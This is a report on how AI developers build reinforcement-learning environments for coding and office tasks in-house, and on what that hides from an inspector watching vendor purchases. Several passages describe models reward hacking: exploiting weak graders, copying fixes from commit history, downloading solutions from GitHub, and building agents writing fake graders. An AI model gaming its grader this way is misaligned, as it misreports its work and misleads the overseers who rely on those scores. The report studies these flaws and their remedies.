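# Building reinforcement-learning environments in-house to avoid vendor visibility

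## What reinforcement-learning environments are and what their sellers can see

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts with a program, and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour whatever scored well. Developers of large language models first used it heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and have since extended it to office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. An RL environment is the software setting in which the model acts during training, including its files, tools and simulated applications. There is now a sizeable trade in building environments and selling them to AI developers.

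Much of what is publicly known about the trade in environments comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026. The interviewees are anonymous and many of them sell environments, so their figures are best treated as no more than informed industry talk.

Purchases of reinforcement-learning environments matter to AI governance because they leave records outside the developer. An inspector could use those records to help determine whether a company was training general autonomous agents. The company, or a state behind it, could respond by building everything in-house with its own staff, software and data. How much this would hide from the inspector depends first on what the environments are and what their sellers know about them.

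### A spreadsheet task, from prompt to weight update

Most commercial environments are secret, but *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete one with thousands of tasks. A task is an instruction to reach a goal inside an environment, together with a grader, which is the program, test suite or judging model that scores the attempt.

Suppose the instruction is to total a company's revenue by region. The model receives a workbook and the instruction, and it has to produce an edited workbook, since an answer in words earns nothing. It works by calling tools. One finds a header, another reads a range of cells, another fills a column with a formula, and a Python interpreter covers whatever the others cannot do. The result of each call comes back to the model before it chooses the next step. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the saved file, is a rollout. The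 system runs many rollouts at once, each with its own isolated file space so that no attempt can overwrite another's workbook. (The general name for an isolated computer or container of this kind is a sandbox.)

The grader then opens the finished workbook in Microsoft Excel, recalculates it and compares a specified block of cells with a reference workbook that holds the right answer. Numbers must match within a small tolerance, and text must match exactly. Many tasks, such as writing a slide deck or a legal memo, have no reference answer. For these, an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria, and another model scores the attempt against it. Both kinds of grader can have flaws that a model can exploit to get a high score without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the quality they cared about most.

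The share of rollouts that succeed is the task's pass rate. Chi and colleagues use a common algorithm called GRPO, which runs a group of rollouts on the same task and gives each one an "advantage":

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of rollout $j$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two rollouts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure roughly −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights and moves on to other tasks.

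Sixty training steps on 5,928 tasks raised a small open model's score on a public spreadsheet test from 19.3% to 23.4%. The paper's headline figure is a near-doubling from 12.0% to 23.4%, but more than half of that gain came from better instructions and tools, before training began. Training also reduced the number of turns per attempt from about 20 to about 11.

### Why tasks wear out

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every score minus the mean is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". The developer pays for the computing but gets no signal for updating the weights. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, proposes sampling more tasks than necessary and discarding every one that the model always passes or always fails.

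Buyers therefore care a good deal about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A minimum makes sense because, at a true pass rate of 2%, the rollouts in a group of 16 will all fail about 72% of the time, and those in a group of 64 about 27% of the time. A task that nobody has ever passed may also be impossible.

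Difficulty also depends on the model, so as training proceeds, more and more tasks approach a 100% pass rate and stop contributing. One interviewee suggested discarding a task at around 70%. Environments last longer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers buy a copied website once and reuse it for later models. If agent training relies on outside sellers, an inspector should therefore expect repeat orders for increasingly hard tasks, and has less reason to look for one large invoice. The head of one start-up, Halluminate, told Fortune that its environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful, though a seller has a commercial reason to think so.

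### Who sells environments and tasks

A vendor here is any outside firm that sells environments, tasks or expert labour to an AI developer. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups that specialise in environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that Halluminate, a recent example, covers only finance and that, according to its chief executive, four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. In one task from its public benchmark, an agent must mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing.

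Few software engineers could write that task or judge the result. Larger firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing sell expert tasks, which are tasks that someone with professional knowledge has written, solved or graded. These firms began by supplying human-labelled data and now sell environments as well. Their main asset is recruitment. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys". In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described the production process. A lawyer outlines a matter from past practice, down to the emails and file sizes. Models help fill in the documents, Mercor loads them into copies of Google's office software, and the lawyer writes questions and a rubric. Foody said Mercor used 2.5 million hours of expert time in one quarter of 2026. The distinction between labour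 firms and environment start-ups is already becoming less clear, since Mercor agreed in July to buy one of the start-ups, Deeptune.

Companies that make business software could also supply environments, because they know their own products better than any imitator. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* describes a simulator with invented customers and multi-step workflows, which the company uses to train agents for itself and its clients. This is different from selling environments to AI developers. Barber and Denain think partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, probably include some work on environments or tasks, but they say they do not know the details.

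### What an order gives away

To fill a custom order, a vendor has to know the client, the professional field, the number of tasks and their due dates. It also knows which applications the model will operate, because it has to build or load them, and roughly how long the work would take a person, which at Mercor ranges from a few hours to a month. Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

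Some vendors can also see where a client's model fails. Mercor, for example, checks that a rubric scores fairly by running ten rollouts of the model the client wants to improve and reviewing the results. Kourabi and Patel believe that at least one large developer requires vendors to follow its own sandbox standards, which would show those vendors part of its technical set-up.

Customers' reactions when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors, in June 2025 showed how revealing this information is. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites five people who said that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Google prepared to leave, and others backed away. Scale mostly sold human-labelled data at the time, so the parallel with environments is loose.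 Still, companies that give up a working supplier to keep a rival from seeing its files must think those files contain something useful to the rival.

Two leaks suggest that vendors hold confidential details of their customers' projects. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages of Scale's project documents that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Mercor confirmed a breach in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites unconfirmed reports that the breach may have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

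The vendor often cannot see how a developer uses an environment. The developer can train on it with RL, run it as a test, or collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between imitation and RL, and the founder said this was "pretty hard to answer". An employee of another start-up guessed that requests for RL outnumbered requests for tests by ten or twenty to one.

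How much a seller learns about a customer also depends on the form of sale. Mercor sells ready-made collections to several customers at once, and those buyers have little need to explain their aims. It also hires out some experts by the hour. The client then organises the work, and Mercor may know little beyond the experts' professions and hours.

Vendors also don't see one another's orders. Stephanie Palazzolo reports in The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that individual teams sign their own contracts at some developers, while a central data team handles all of them at others. Even inside Mercor, separate teams serve the most important clients. A specialist like Halluminate would see a developer's demand for finance tasks but not what that developer was buying in law or medicine.

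### Why an inspector would want the records

Suppose that a law or an international agreement permitted narrow AI tools, such as a system that reads X-rays, and forbade general autonomous agents. This hypothetical narrow-tool rule is a useful test case because the line it draws depends largely on what a developer trains its model to do, and sellers' order books record that fairly directly. A maker of X-ray software has no evident use for a copy of Slack, a law firm's document store and tens of thousands of office tasks. The developer does not control the companies that hold these records, so an inspector could compare them with the developer's own account.

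The other way to find out is to inspect the training itself. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine environments, rollouts and training data to catch models that covertly pursue their own goals. That purpose is unrelated to a narrow-tool rule, but inspections under such a rule would face the same obstacles. The material is among the most sensitive a developer owns, and Apollo does not expect regulation to make the inspections it proposes mandatory in time. Purchase records would be much easier to obtain, though perhaps not easy, since Apollo counts the sources of a developer's RL data among the secrets a person could reveal in a sentence or two.

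A single order would prove little about whether a developer was breaking a rule that allowed only narrow AI tools. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, buys legal environments from Mercor, and that might be lawful under such a rule. If a developer bought the same environments along with others for finance, medicine and customer service, the combination would suggest that it was building a more general system. A specialist vendor doesn't see the other purchases, so an inspector would need records from many vendors or from the buyer.

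Training can also improve a model's performance on tasks beyond those the developer bought. Chi and colleagues trained a model only on questions from a public spreadsheet forum, and its overall pass rate on professional tasks in finance, supply chains and other fields rose from 8.4% to 17.2%, though its pass rate in real estate did not change.

A rule against agents would presumably cover both imitation and RL, since both produce an agent, so it matters little which one a buyer is doing. Testing is harder to tell apart from training, because a law-abiding developer might buy office tasks to show that its model cannot do them. The number of tasks helps at the extremes. Halluminate's benchmark has only 88 tasks, and no developer needs 50,000 new ones a month for testing. The number helps less in between, where training sets and tests can be similar in size. Foody described a training run on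 just 1,800 tasks that took a model from 4.7% to 26.6% on corporate law, and GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has more than 1,000 tasks.

### Ordinary reasons to build in-house

Developers had commercial reasons to make their own environments long before anyone proposed monitoring their purchases. According to Barber and Denain, developers that do so avoid paying the vendor's margin, keep their training priorities confidential, and in some fields, especially AI research, already employ the best experts. One founder told them of "substantially more in-housing" as developers built up their own data teams. After the Scale affair, Foody also said that many developers wanted to hire their own labellers to keep data secure.

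A drop in a developer's orders from environment vendors gives an inspector only weak evidence of evasion unless something else supports it. A developer would take the same steps to hide its plans from rivals as to hide them from a regulator, and orders would drop in both cases.

Developers seem to be adding their own production to what they buy from vendors, with little sign so far that it is replacing those purchases. Foody argues that vendors' talent networks and software give them economies of scale that a single developer cannot match. As a vendor, he has an interest in saying so, but Mercor's expert hours did grow through mid-2026, after the founder cited by Barber and Denain had noticed the turn to in-house work.

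## Building coding environments from software repositories

Programming is the field where an AI developer can most easily do without vendors, because programmers have already written most of what a training task needs. GitHub and similar websites host millions of software projects, each with a repository that holds its files and a record of every change to them. When someone files a bug report, called an issue, a programmer writes a fix, usually adds tests that check it, and asks the project's maintainers to merge the change into the main code. The issue can serve as the instruction, the code before the fix as the environment, and the tests as the grader.

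### From a merged fix to a training task

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), automated the whole conversion at Nebius, a cloud-computing company. They began with about 450,000 code changes linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories of mostly Python code with licences that allow reuse. They kept a change only if maintainers had merged it and it resolved a single issue, touched no more than 15 files, and altered both the program and its tests. About 153,400 changes remained. The system split each into the fix, which is the answer, and the tests, which it kept for grading.

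Installation is the difficult step. Old code runs only with the right versions of the software it depends on, and each project documents these differently. A language model read files such as the project's introductory notes and wrote an installation recipe. If the installation or the tests crashed, the model read the error log and revised the recipe. Even so, it found a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

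The system then built a container from the recipe and ran the tests with and without the fix. At least one test had to fail without the fix, and every test had to pass with it. This shows that the grader can tell the maintainers' fix from no fix at all, but not that it would judge a different solution correctly.

The procedure produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 changes, a yield of 4.7%. Roughly a third of the changes survived the filters, and 14% of those survived installation and testing. The 4.7% overstates the yield from changes in general, because every change in the starting pool already had a linked issue. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) also counts changes without one. Of its 29.5 million initial changes, 8.6 million had tests, and 806,000 of those also had a linked issue. The final set contained 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, or about one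 task for every 920 initial changes.

A low yield is tolerable because the repositories are free. For the second version, the model calls that wrote installation recipes for 21,692 repositories cost about $1,900, and building the containers took about 26,400 machine-hours. The team allowed only one installation attempt per repository. In a trial on 103 projects with known working set-ups, the best agent succeeded 27% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within ten. A developer with more computing power could therefore get considerably more tasks from the same code.

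### Inserting bugs into working code

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work by setting up the environment before creating the tasks. They installed the current version of a project once and then broke it in hundreds of different ways, so all the project's tasks shared one environment.

SWE-smith makes bugs in four ways. The first asks a language model to write one, either by altering a function or by rewriting it from its description without seeing the original. The second makes mechanical edits, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. The third combines several of these bugs into one task, and the fourth has a model undo a past fix in the current code. A candidate becomes a task only if it breaks a test that passed before. A model can then write a bug report for the task.

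| Method | Tasks | Candidates that broke a test | Model cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alters a function | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ |
| Model rewrites a function | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ |
| Mechanical edits | 15,641 | 40.2% | none |
| Combined bugs | 10,092 | 96.9% | none |
| Past fix undone | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ |

The total was 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, at a cost of $1,360, or less than three cents a task, plus about 20 hours of one author's time. The $1,360 covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Reports for the rest, at 2.54 cents each, would have added about $1,000.

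The bugs that are cheapest to produce are not the best for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model separately on solutions to tasks from each method except combination and compared the results on a public coding test. Training on undone fixes gave the highest score, 9.2%, and training on altered functions, the largest group in the collection, gave the lowest, 5.7%. Many of the tasks are also too easy. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on SWE-smith's tasks. It discarded tasks that the model solved in all four attempts, along with others that were impractical to run, which left about 6,000 for training.

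Later work has made the bugs more realistic. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained a model on 13,407 real fixes to write bugs like those programmers make. *Change2Task* (2026) developed the method of undoing past changes and turned 900 of 1,130 (80%) into working tasks. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the reconstructed tasks and the same share of the originals, so moving the bugs into current code did not make them easier overall.

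Inserting bugs gives a developer many tasks from few projects, and this may be the wrong thing to multiply. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted the following curve to the results of many training runs:

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so lower is better. $D$ is the amount of one kind of training material, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ gets. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.44 for new repositories, applications or websites, but only 0.07 for new content within them, such as another issue in the same repository. Doubling the number of repositories, applications or websites would therefore cut the removable loss by about 26%, while doubling the content within them would cut it by about 5%. The experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and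 software tasks from only 11 repositories, and He and colleagues defend the ranking of the exponents but not their exact values. If the ranking is right, 50,000 bugs from 128 projects are a good deal less useful for training than 50,000 bugs from thousands of projects.

### The largest pipelines of 2026

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published collection, with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. The team, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, started from 33.3 million code changes and filtered them to about a million candidates. Their building agent could switch a project between its broken and fixed states, test its own grader, and revise its work for up to 100 turns. It ran on a model that Alibaba had trained for this job. On a set of 320 code changes, that model built a valid environment 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for Claude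 Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest commercial models.

Building agents of this kind can cheat too. Some of the graders they wrote searched the source code for the text of the fix and never ran the program. Such a grader passes the before-and-after check but is useless for training. Alibaba had the model that ran the building agent also inspect every grader and reject the fakes while the agent was still working.

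Chen and colleagues give no cost in dollars. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of costs, for a collection called OpenSWE. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 turning 572,114 code changes into 45,320 environments, about $20 each, and the work took two weeks on 64 servers. The total is far more than Nebius's $1,900, partly because Nebius's figure covers only the model calls for installation, and partly because Nebius wrote one recipe per repository, while Fu and colleagues had agents write a container and a grader for every change.

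Fu and colleagues then spent another $576,000 having a model, GLM-4.7, attempt the tasks and sorting them by difficulty. Only about 9,000 environments remained, which brings the total cost to roughly $163 per environment kept. They kept tasks that the model solved once or twice in four attempts, so the other 36,000 were not all defective, and some could have been too hard or too easy. GLM-4.7 is well behind today's best models, and a leading developer would probably find many more of the tasks too easy for its own model.

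The share of tasks that are invalid is harder to establish, because the available figures measure different faults and can't be combined into an overall rate. When Fu and colleagues ran SWE-rebench's published tasks on their own servers, they had to drop about 12% because some of the reference fixes failed. SWE-rebench V2 includes a further 120,000 tasks for which a model wrote the instructions. Badertdinov and colleagues checked 509 instructions produced in the same way and found that 23% leaked some detail of the solution and 2.4% gave it away outright. Chen and colleagues rate their collection about as good as SWE-rebench, based on the ratings of a judging agent that agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

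Other Chinese developers run similar systems. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. Kuaishou raised its rate of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2% by using templates and a library of recipes that had worked before. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

DeepSeek was already doing this in 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks drawn from issues and fixes on GitHub, and DeepSeek's own model handled the installation. The report on its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes infrastructure for such training in which a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. This figure measures capacity and is a poor guide to the number of tasks, because one task can occupy many sandboxes and DeepSeek also uses the platform for testing.

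### Weak tests

Programmers write tests to protect their own project, and those tests are often unsuitable for grading somebody else's solution. Some check too little or check the wrong thing. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the issue specifies comparing the full identifier, but the test compares only the first seven characters. Other tests are too strict. Badertdinov and colleagues found some that require a particular function name the issue never mentions. A correct solution with a different name then scores zero, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

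Reflection, an American developer of open models, uses agents to check the tests for its tasks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one agent tries to write a reasonable solution that the tests reject, and another tries to write a bad solution that they accept. Reflection discards tasks that fail these checks.

Checking graders may now take more effort than building environments. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned 242 real conversations with coding assistants into tasks. Writing and calibrating the tests accounted for 58% of all the text its models read and wrote in the process, while rebuilding the environments accounted for 2.5%. This is one project, but installation was the main obstacle for Nebius only a year earlier.

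### Solutions in the code history

If a developer copies a repository's full commit history into the environment, the history will include the fix that the model is supposed to write. The model can find that fix with a single command and copy it, which is reward hacking.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports this flaw in OpenSWE and in an older public collection, SWE-Gym. SWE-smith had a variant in which the inserted bug was an uncommitted edit, so one command displayed it and another restored the original code. The remedy was to rebuild each repository so that nothing later than the task was reachable. After that clean-up, an audit of 66 sessions on OpenSWE tasks found that the model had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of them. In SWE-rebench V2, such downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 full scores.

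Developers therefore also have to restrict internet access, and they differ on how much version history to delete. Kuaishou removes all of it, which is safe but prevents the model from looking through older versions to find where a bug came from. *FrogNano* (2026) points out that this is ordinary debugging and that only later changes leak the answer. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a system that blocks the model's attempts to fetch the solution and returns a warning. When the researchers lifted the block after training, the model's score fell slightly, which they attribute to the model never having learned to cheat well.

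None of this gives vendors much of an advantage, because the flaws are well known and a competent team can apply developers' published fixes to its own tasks.

### Few long tasks

Tasks mined from repositories are mostly small. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes three files and 34 lines. This is partly deliberate, because large changes tend to mix several purposes and are hard to describe in one instruction. Alibaba filtered out the biggest changes for similar reasons. SWE-rebench V2 also covers only software that runs in a single container, which excludes many systems with separate databases and services.

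One way to make tasks longer is to remove more code. Reflection's agents delete a whole feature and its tests from a working project, and the model has to rewrite the feature. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) has the model rebuild an entire project from a specification. The projects have up to 40,000 lines and need no outside services, graphical interface or special hardware. *CodeMidas* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, makes tasks from source code alone, without issues or past changes. Its 5,545 tasks improved a Xiaomi model on five outside tests.

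These methods produce bigger tasks, but a model rebuilding a finished program has a fairly complete specification, which a programmer starting a new program rarely has. Writing hard tasks by hand is slow. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* cites more than 40 hours of a maintainer's work for each task in FrontierCode, a human-written benchmark.

### Why private code is valuable

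A developer's own repositories avoid some of these problems. The model cannot download the fix from GitHub, and it is unlikely to have memorised the code in earlier training, a risk that Badertdinov and colleagues raise about public tasks. Private code can also include the large systems of connected services that SWE-rebench V2 leaves out. If He and colleagues are right, adding an unfamiliar project is more useful than adding another bug from a familiar one.

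That last point also limits what a developer can do with its own code. Even a large AI company has far fewer projects than the 52,960 that Alibaba drew from GitHub, and they probably resemble one another. Conversations with a coding assistant may get around this, because they show what programmers ask for in their own projects. The *Harvesting* project made usable tasks from 72% of the 338 episodes it selected. A developer with a popular assistant has many more such episodes, but its contracts with customers may forbid training on them. It would have to buy or license other companies' code, which would create another kind of purchase record.

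### How much one team could replace

The teams behind these collections seem to be small. *SWE-rebench V2* has four authors, *daVinci-Env* has 18 and *SWE-Universe* has 19. Author lists are an imperfect guide to headcount, but nothing suggests that the work took hundreds of people. A single engineering team at a well-funded developer could probably replace vendors altogether for bug fixes and modest features.

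Vendors still have an advantage in difficult tasks with reliable graders. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set of 1,700 tasks from Surge AI. Experts wrote each task from scratch, so there is no public fix for a model to find, and gave it precise requirements and hidden tests.

Reflection has used all three sources and compares them in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Public tasks were useful early on but needed heavy filtering once the model was strong. Vendors' tasks were good and hard but expensive. Reflection's own pipelines met its needs for quality, difficulty and quantity, but it still kept vendors' tasks in the mix for work on repositories and on the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing instructions. A developer with no reason to hide its work from vendors may well keep buying tasks even when it could stop.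 If it stopped buying in order to hide, it would lose some hard tasks and have to spend more on checking its own.

An inspector who found that a developer had bought no coding environments could therefore conclude very little. This matters beyond programming, because the command line has become the main way for a text-based model to control a computer, and the same report lists system administration, scientific computing and cybersecurity among its uses. A developer could train an agent with fairly broad abilities without buying any tasks, if the agent can do the work by typing commands and a program can check the result.

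## Building copies of applications and simulated tools

Much office work happens in commercial applications such as Slack, a messaging service, and Salesforce, which keeps records of customers and sales. GitHub has a public archive of past programming problems and their solutions, but office software has no comparable archive. Models can rarely practise on the live service, because thousands of rollouts would each have to start from the same data, and a mistake could email a real customer. A developer therefore has to run the real program in isolation, as Chi and colleagues did with Excel, or build a copy.

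### The parts of a working copy

In a copy of a customer-records system like Salesforce, a model might be asked to reassign the deals of a salesperson who has left the company. It must give each open deal to the colleague who covers that deal's region and leave the closed deals unchanged. The copy needs seven parts, and each can fail in a way that would not be visible in a screenshot.

| Part | What it does here | A hidden fault |
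|---|---|---|
| Interface | Shows deals and lets the model search and edit them | The "reassign" button updates the screen but not the database |
| Database | Stores customers, deals, owners and the links between them | A deal can have an owner who does not exist |
| Starting data | Supplies a believable company, with duplicates and gaps | Every name is unique, so the model never has to tell two people apart |
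| Permissions | Limit who may see or change each record | Any user can reassign any deal |
| Reset function | Restores the starting data before each rollout | Some changes from the last rollout remain |
| Task set | Gives instructions that the data make possible | An instruction refers to a region that nobody covers |
| Grader | Compares the final database with the correct outcome | It checks that the open deals moved, but ignores the closed ones |

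These faults damage training in different ways. If the button does nothing, every rollout fails and the model learns nothing. If the reset is incomplete, a rollout's score depends partly on what an earlier one left behind, so training rewards or penalises actions that didn't affect the result. The weak grader is worse, because a model that moves every deal, including closed ones, gets full marks and becomes more likely to do it again. Missing permissions don't cause wrong scores, but they leave the model with no practice in handling a refusal.

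In early 2026, a researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that there were good reasons to copy websites, but that in practice people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means having a model write software with little checking of the result. Coding models have improved a good deal since then, and a better model will make fewer simple bugs. But it still has no way to determine how a product behaves in cases the manual doesn't cover, such as when two people edit the same record at once, unless it or a person can test the real product.

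Good copies are expensive, but a single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain give prices from about $20,000 for a website to about $300,000 for an application like Slack.

### Environments without a screen

A developer can leave out the user interface. The model then receives a list of functions to call by name, such as one that finds a salesperson's deals and another that changes a deal's owner. Many real products offer functions like these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. The database can be a set of variables in a small program, and restarting the program resets it. Permissions, tasks and graders need as much care as they do with a user interface.

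This lighter form doesn't teach a model to find a button on a crowded screen. To learn that, the model has to control a browser or work from screenshots with clicks and keystrokes, and agents can use some business software only in these ways. The difference would hardly matter under a narrow-tool rule, because a model that reassigns deals by calling functions is as much an agent as one that clicks.

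The cheapest option is to have a language model simulate the application by inventing a plausible reply to each call. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) decided against this in *EnvScaler* because such simulations are inconsistent. A deal the agent has just closed might be open again ten calls later. Their system, built at Renmin University of China, instead has models write ordinary programs, which keep track of their data.

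### Writing an environment for about a dollar

EnvScaler starts from two public collections of tasks for models that use tools. A model removes tasks that don't need an application with stored data. For each remaining task, it describes an application in which the task could take place. After removing near-duplicates, the system plans each application's data, rules and tools. It then writes the code, beginning with the variables that hold the data and adding one function per tool.

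Song and colleagues test each environment in 100 rounds. In each round, one model, which has no access to the code, calls a tool with either a sensible request or a deliberately bad one, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code, the reply and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool worked correctly. Song and colleagues discard any environment that passes fewer than 85% of the rounds. They kept 191, with an average of almost 19 tools each. The cut-off is fairly lenient, since an environment can pass even if its tools failed in 15 of the 100 calls.

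To create each scenario, a model then fills the environment with starting data, writes a task that the data make possible, and breaks the task into a checklist. For each item, it writes a short function that inspects the final data, so an agent can take any route to the goal. The score is the share of items that pass. The 191 environments have about 7,000 scenarios.

An environment cost $1.02 in model calls, of which 77 cents went to testing and 25 cents to writing the code. A scenario cost just over six cents. At those rates the whole collection would cost about $640, but Song and colleagues measured the costs on a small batch and did not count staff time.

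Song and colleagues trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, first to imitate a larger model's attempts and then with RL. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.9% to 41.9% on a public test of multi-step tool use. It rose less, from 38.2% to 44.8%, on Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. They attribute the smaller gain to Tau-Bench's complicated rules, which are also the weakest point of their method. Models made up the business logic of all 191 environments, and the programs don't imitate the delays, dropped connections and odd errors of real systems.

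Even so, imitation training on the half of the environments least like the test's applications helped about as much as training on the half most like them. A developer who wants a general gain in tool use may therefore not need to copy any particular product.

### Getting more from environments that already exist

Each EnvScaler task stays inside one application, but office work often involves several. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of planning a trip, where the choice of restaurant depends on when the flight lands and where the hotel is. A developer can't simply combine separately built environments, because the same hotel may have one address in the booking system and another on the map.

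CrossEnv, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Alibaba, first lists the kinds of things each environment deals with, such as people, cities and hotels, and the tools that act on them. Kinds that appear in several environments link those environments. The system picks a linked group of tools, sets a goal that requires every tool in the group, and corrects the data until the environments agree. It then runs a reference solution and uses the outcome to write a grader. It keeps a task if the reference solution works again after a reset and a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

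The links greatly increase the number of possible tasks. A pool of 100 environments yielded 51,566 candidates and took 206 million tokens to build (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), or about 4,000 tokens per candidate. That figure understates the work behind each finished task, because it excludes filling in the task's data, writing its grader and running the five attempts, and some candidates will fail at that stage. Each environment took about 2.1 million tokens to build, compared with 1.8 million for EnvScaler's, so the saving in tokens per candidate comes entirely from using each environment in hundreds of candidate tasks.

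Training on the combined tasks seems to help, at least with small models. Yu and colleagues used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.0% on a test of general assistant work when its training tasks crossed environments and 15.4% when they did not. Several leading models scored above 70% on the same test, so it is unclear how much they would gain.

This kind of reuse matters for purchase monitoring because a mixture of fields is one of the more revealing patterns in a developer's orders. If the developer combines environments itself, that pattern does not appear in any vendor's sales records.

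Old environments can also yield harder tasks. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the environments of three public tests so that each goal stayed the same but took more steps to reach. For example, the agent might have to rebuild an index and prepare an export before it could open a piece of evidence. On one test of 105 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 82.9% to 5.7%.

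Since tasks become too easy as models improve, a method like this could reduce a developer's need for new ones. The added difficulty is rather artificial, though. When Jing and colleagues removed the added prerequisites from 15 of the hardened environments, the same model went from solving none to solving all 15. Small models trained to imitate solutions from the hardened environments scored about ten points higher on the original tests than models trained to imitate ordinary solutions. However, the two sets of solutions came from different collections, so the hardening may not explain the whole gain.

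### Generators with a built-in answer

When a model writes both a task and its grader, the two may not match, and a mistake can go unnoticed. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from the answer. In one of its tasks, an agent has to build a clean database from six months of messy retail data. A program first generates the correct customers, products and transactions. It writes them to ordinary files and checks that the files contain enough information to recover the original. Then it damages the files according to a recorded plan, for instance by duplicating some records and removing others. The agent receives only the damaged files, and the grader compares the agent's database with the hidden original.

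Coding agents wrote these generator programs, and the researchers, at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed each specification. Each new random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices) produces an environment with different names, values and faults. This takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and no calls to a model, excluding the labour of writing and checking the generators, which is probably most of the work. The collection has 1,170 environments in seven fields, including data engineering, security and quantum computing.

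Every environment must pass eight checks. One requires that 14 kinds of cheating, such as submitting an empty file or a copy of the input, all score zero. Another requires two separately written solvers to produce identical output.

Because the program has the correct state after every stage, the grader can also give credit for partial progress, which is important for long tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model solved only about 3% of the environments before training, so most groups of rollouts would have contained only failures. After training with partial credit, the model's success rate on 18 hard command-line tasks from a public test rose from 4% to 10%. A 320-billion-parameter model trained the same way improved from 29% to 37%.

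Partial credit may have mattered more than the quality of the tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with partial credit improved only slightly, from an average score of 0.25 to 0.29 on a small test. It did not improve when the same tasks were graded only as pass or fail at the end, or when it trained on tasks with graders written by a language model.

The generators have a narrower range than the other systems. All the tasks run on the command line, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that each new workflow needs new components, which someone has to write and validate. The approach suits work where the right answer can be recovered, such as repairing records, and would be hard to extend to writing a persuasive memo.

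### New environments compared with new tasks

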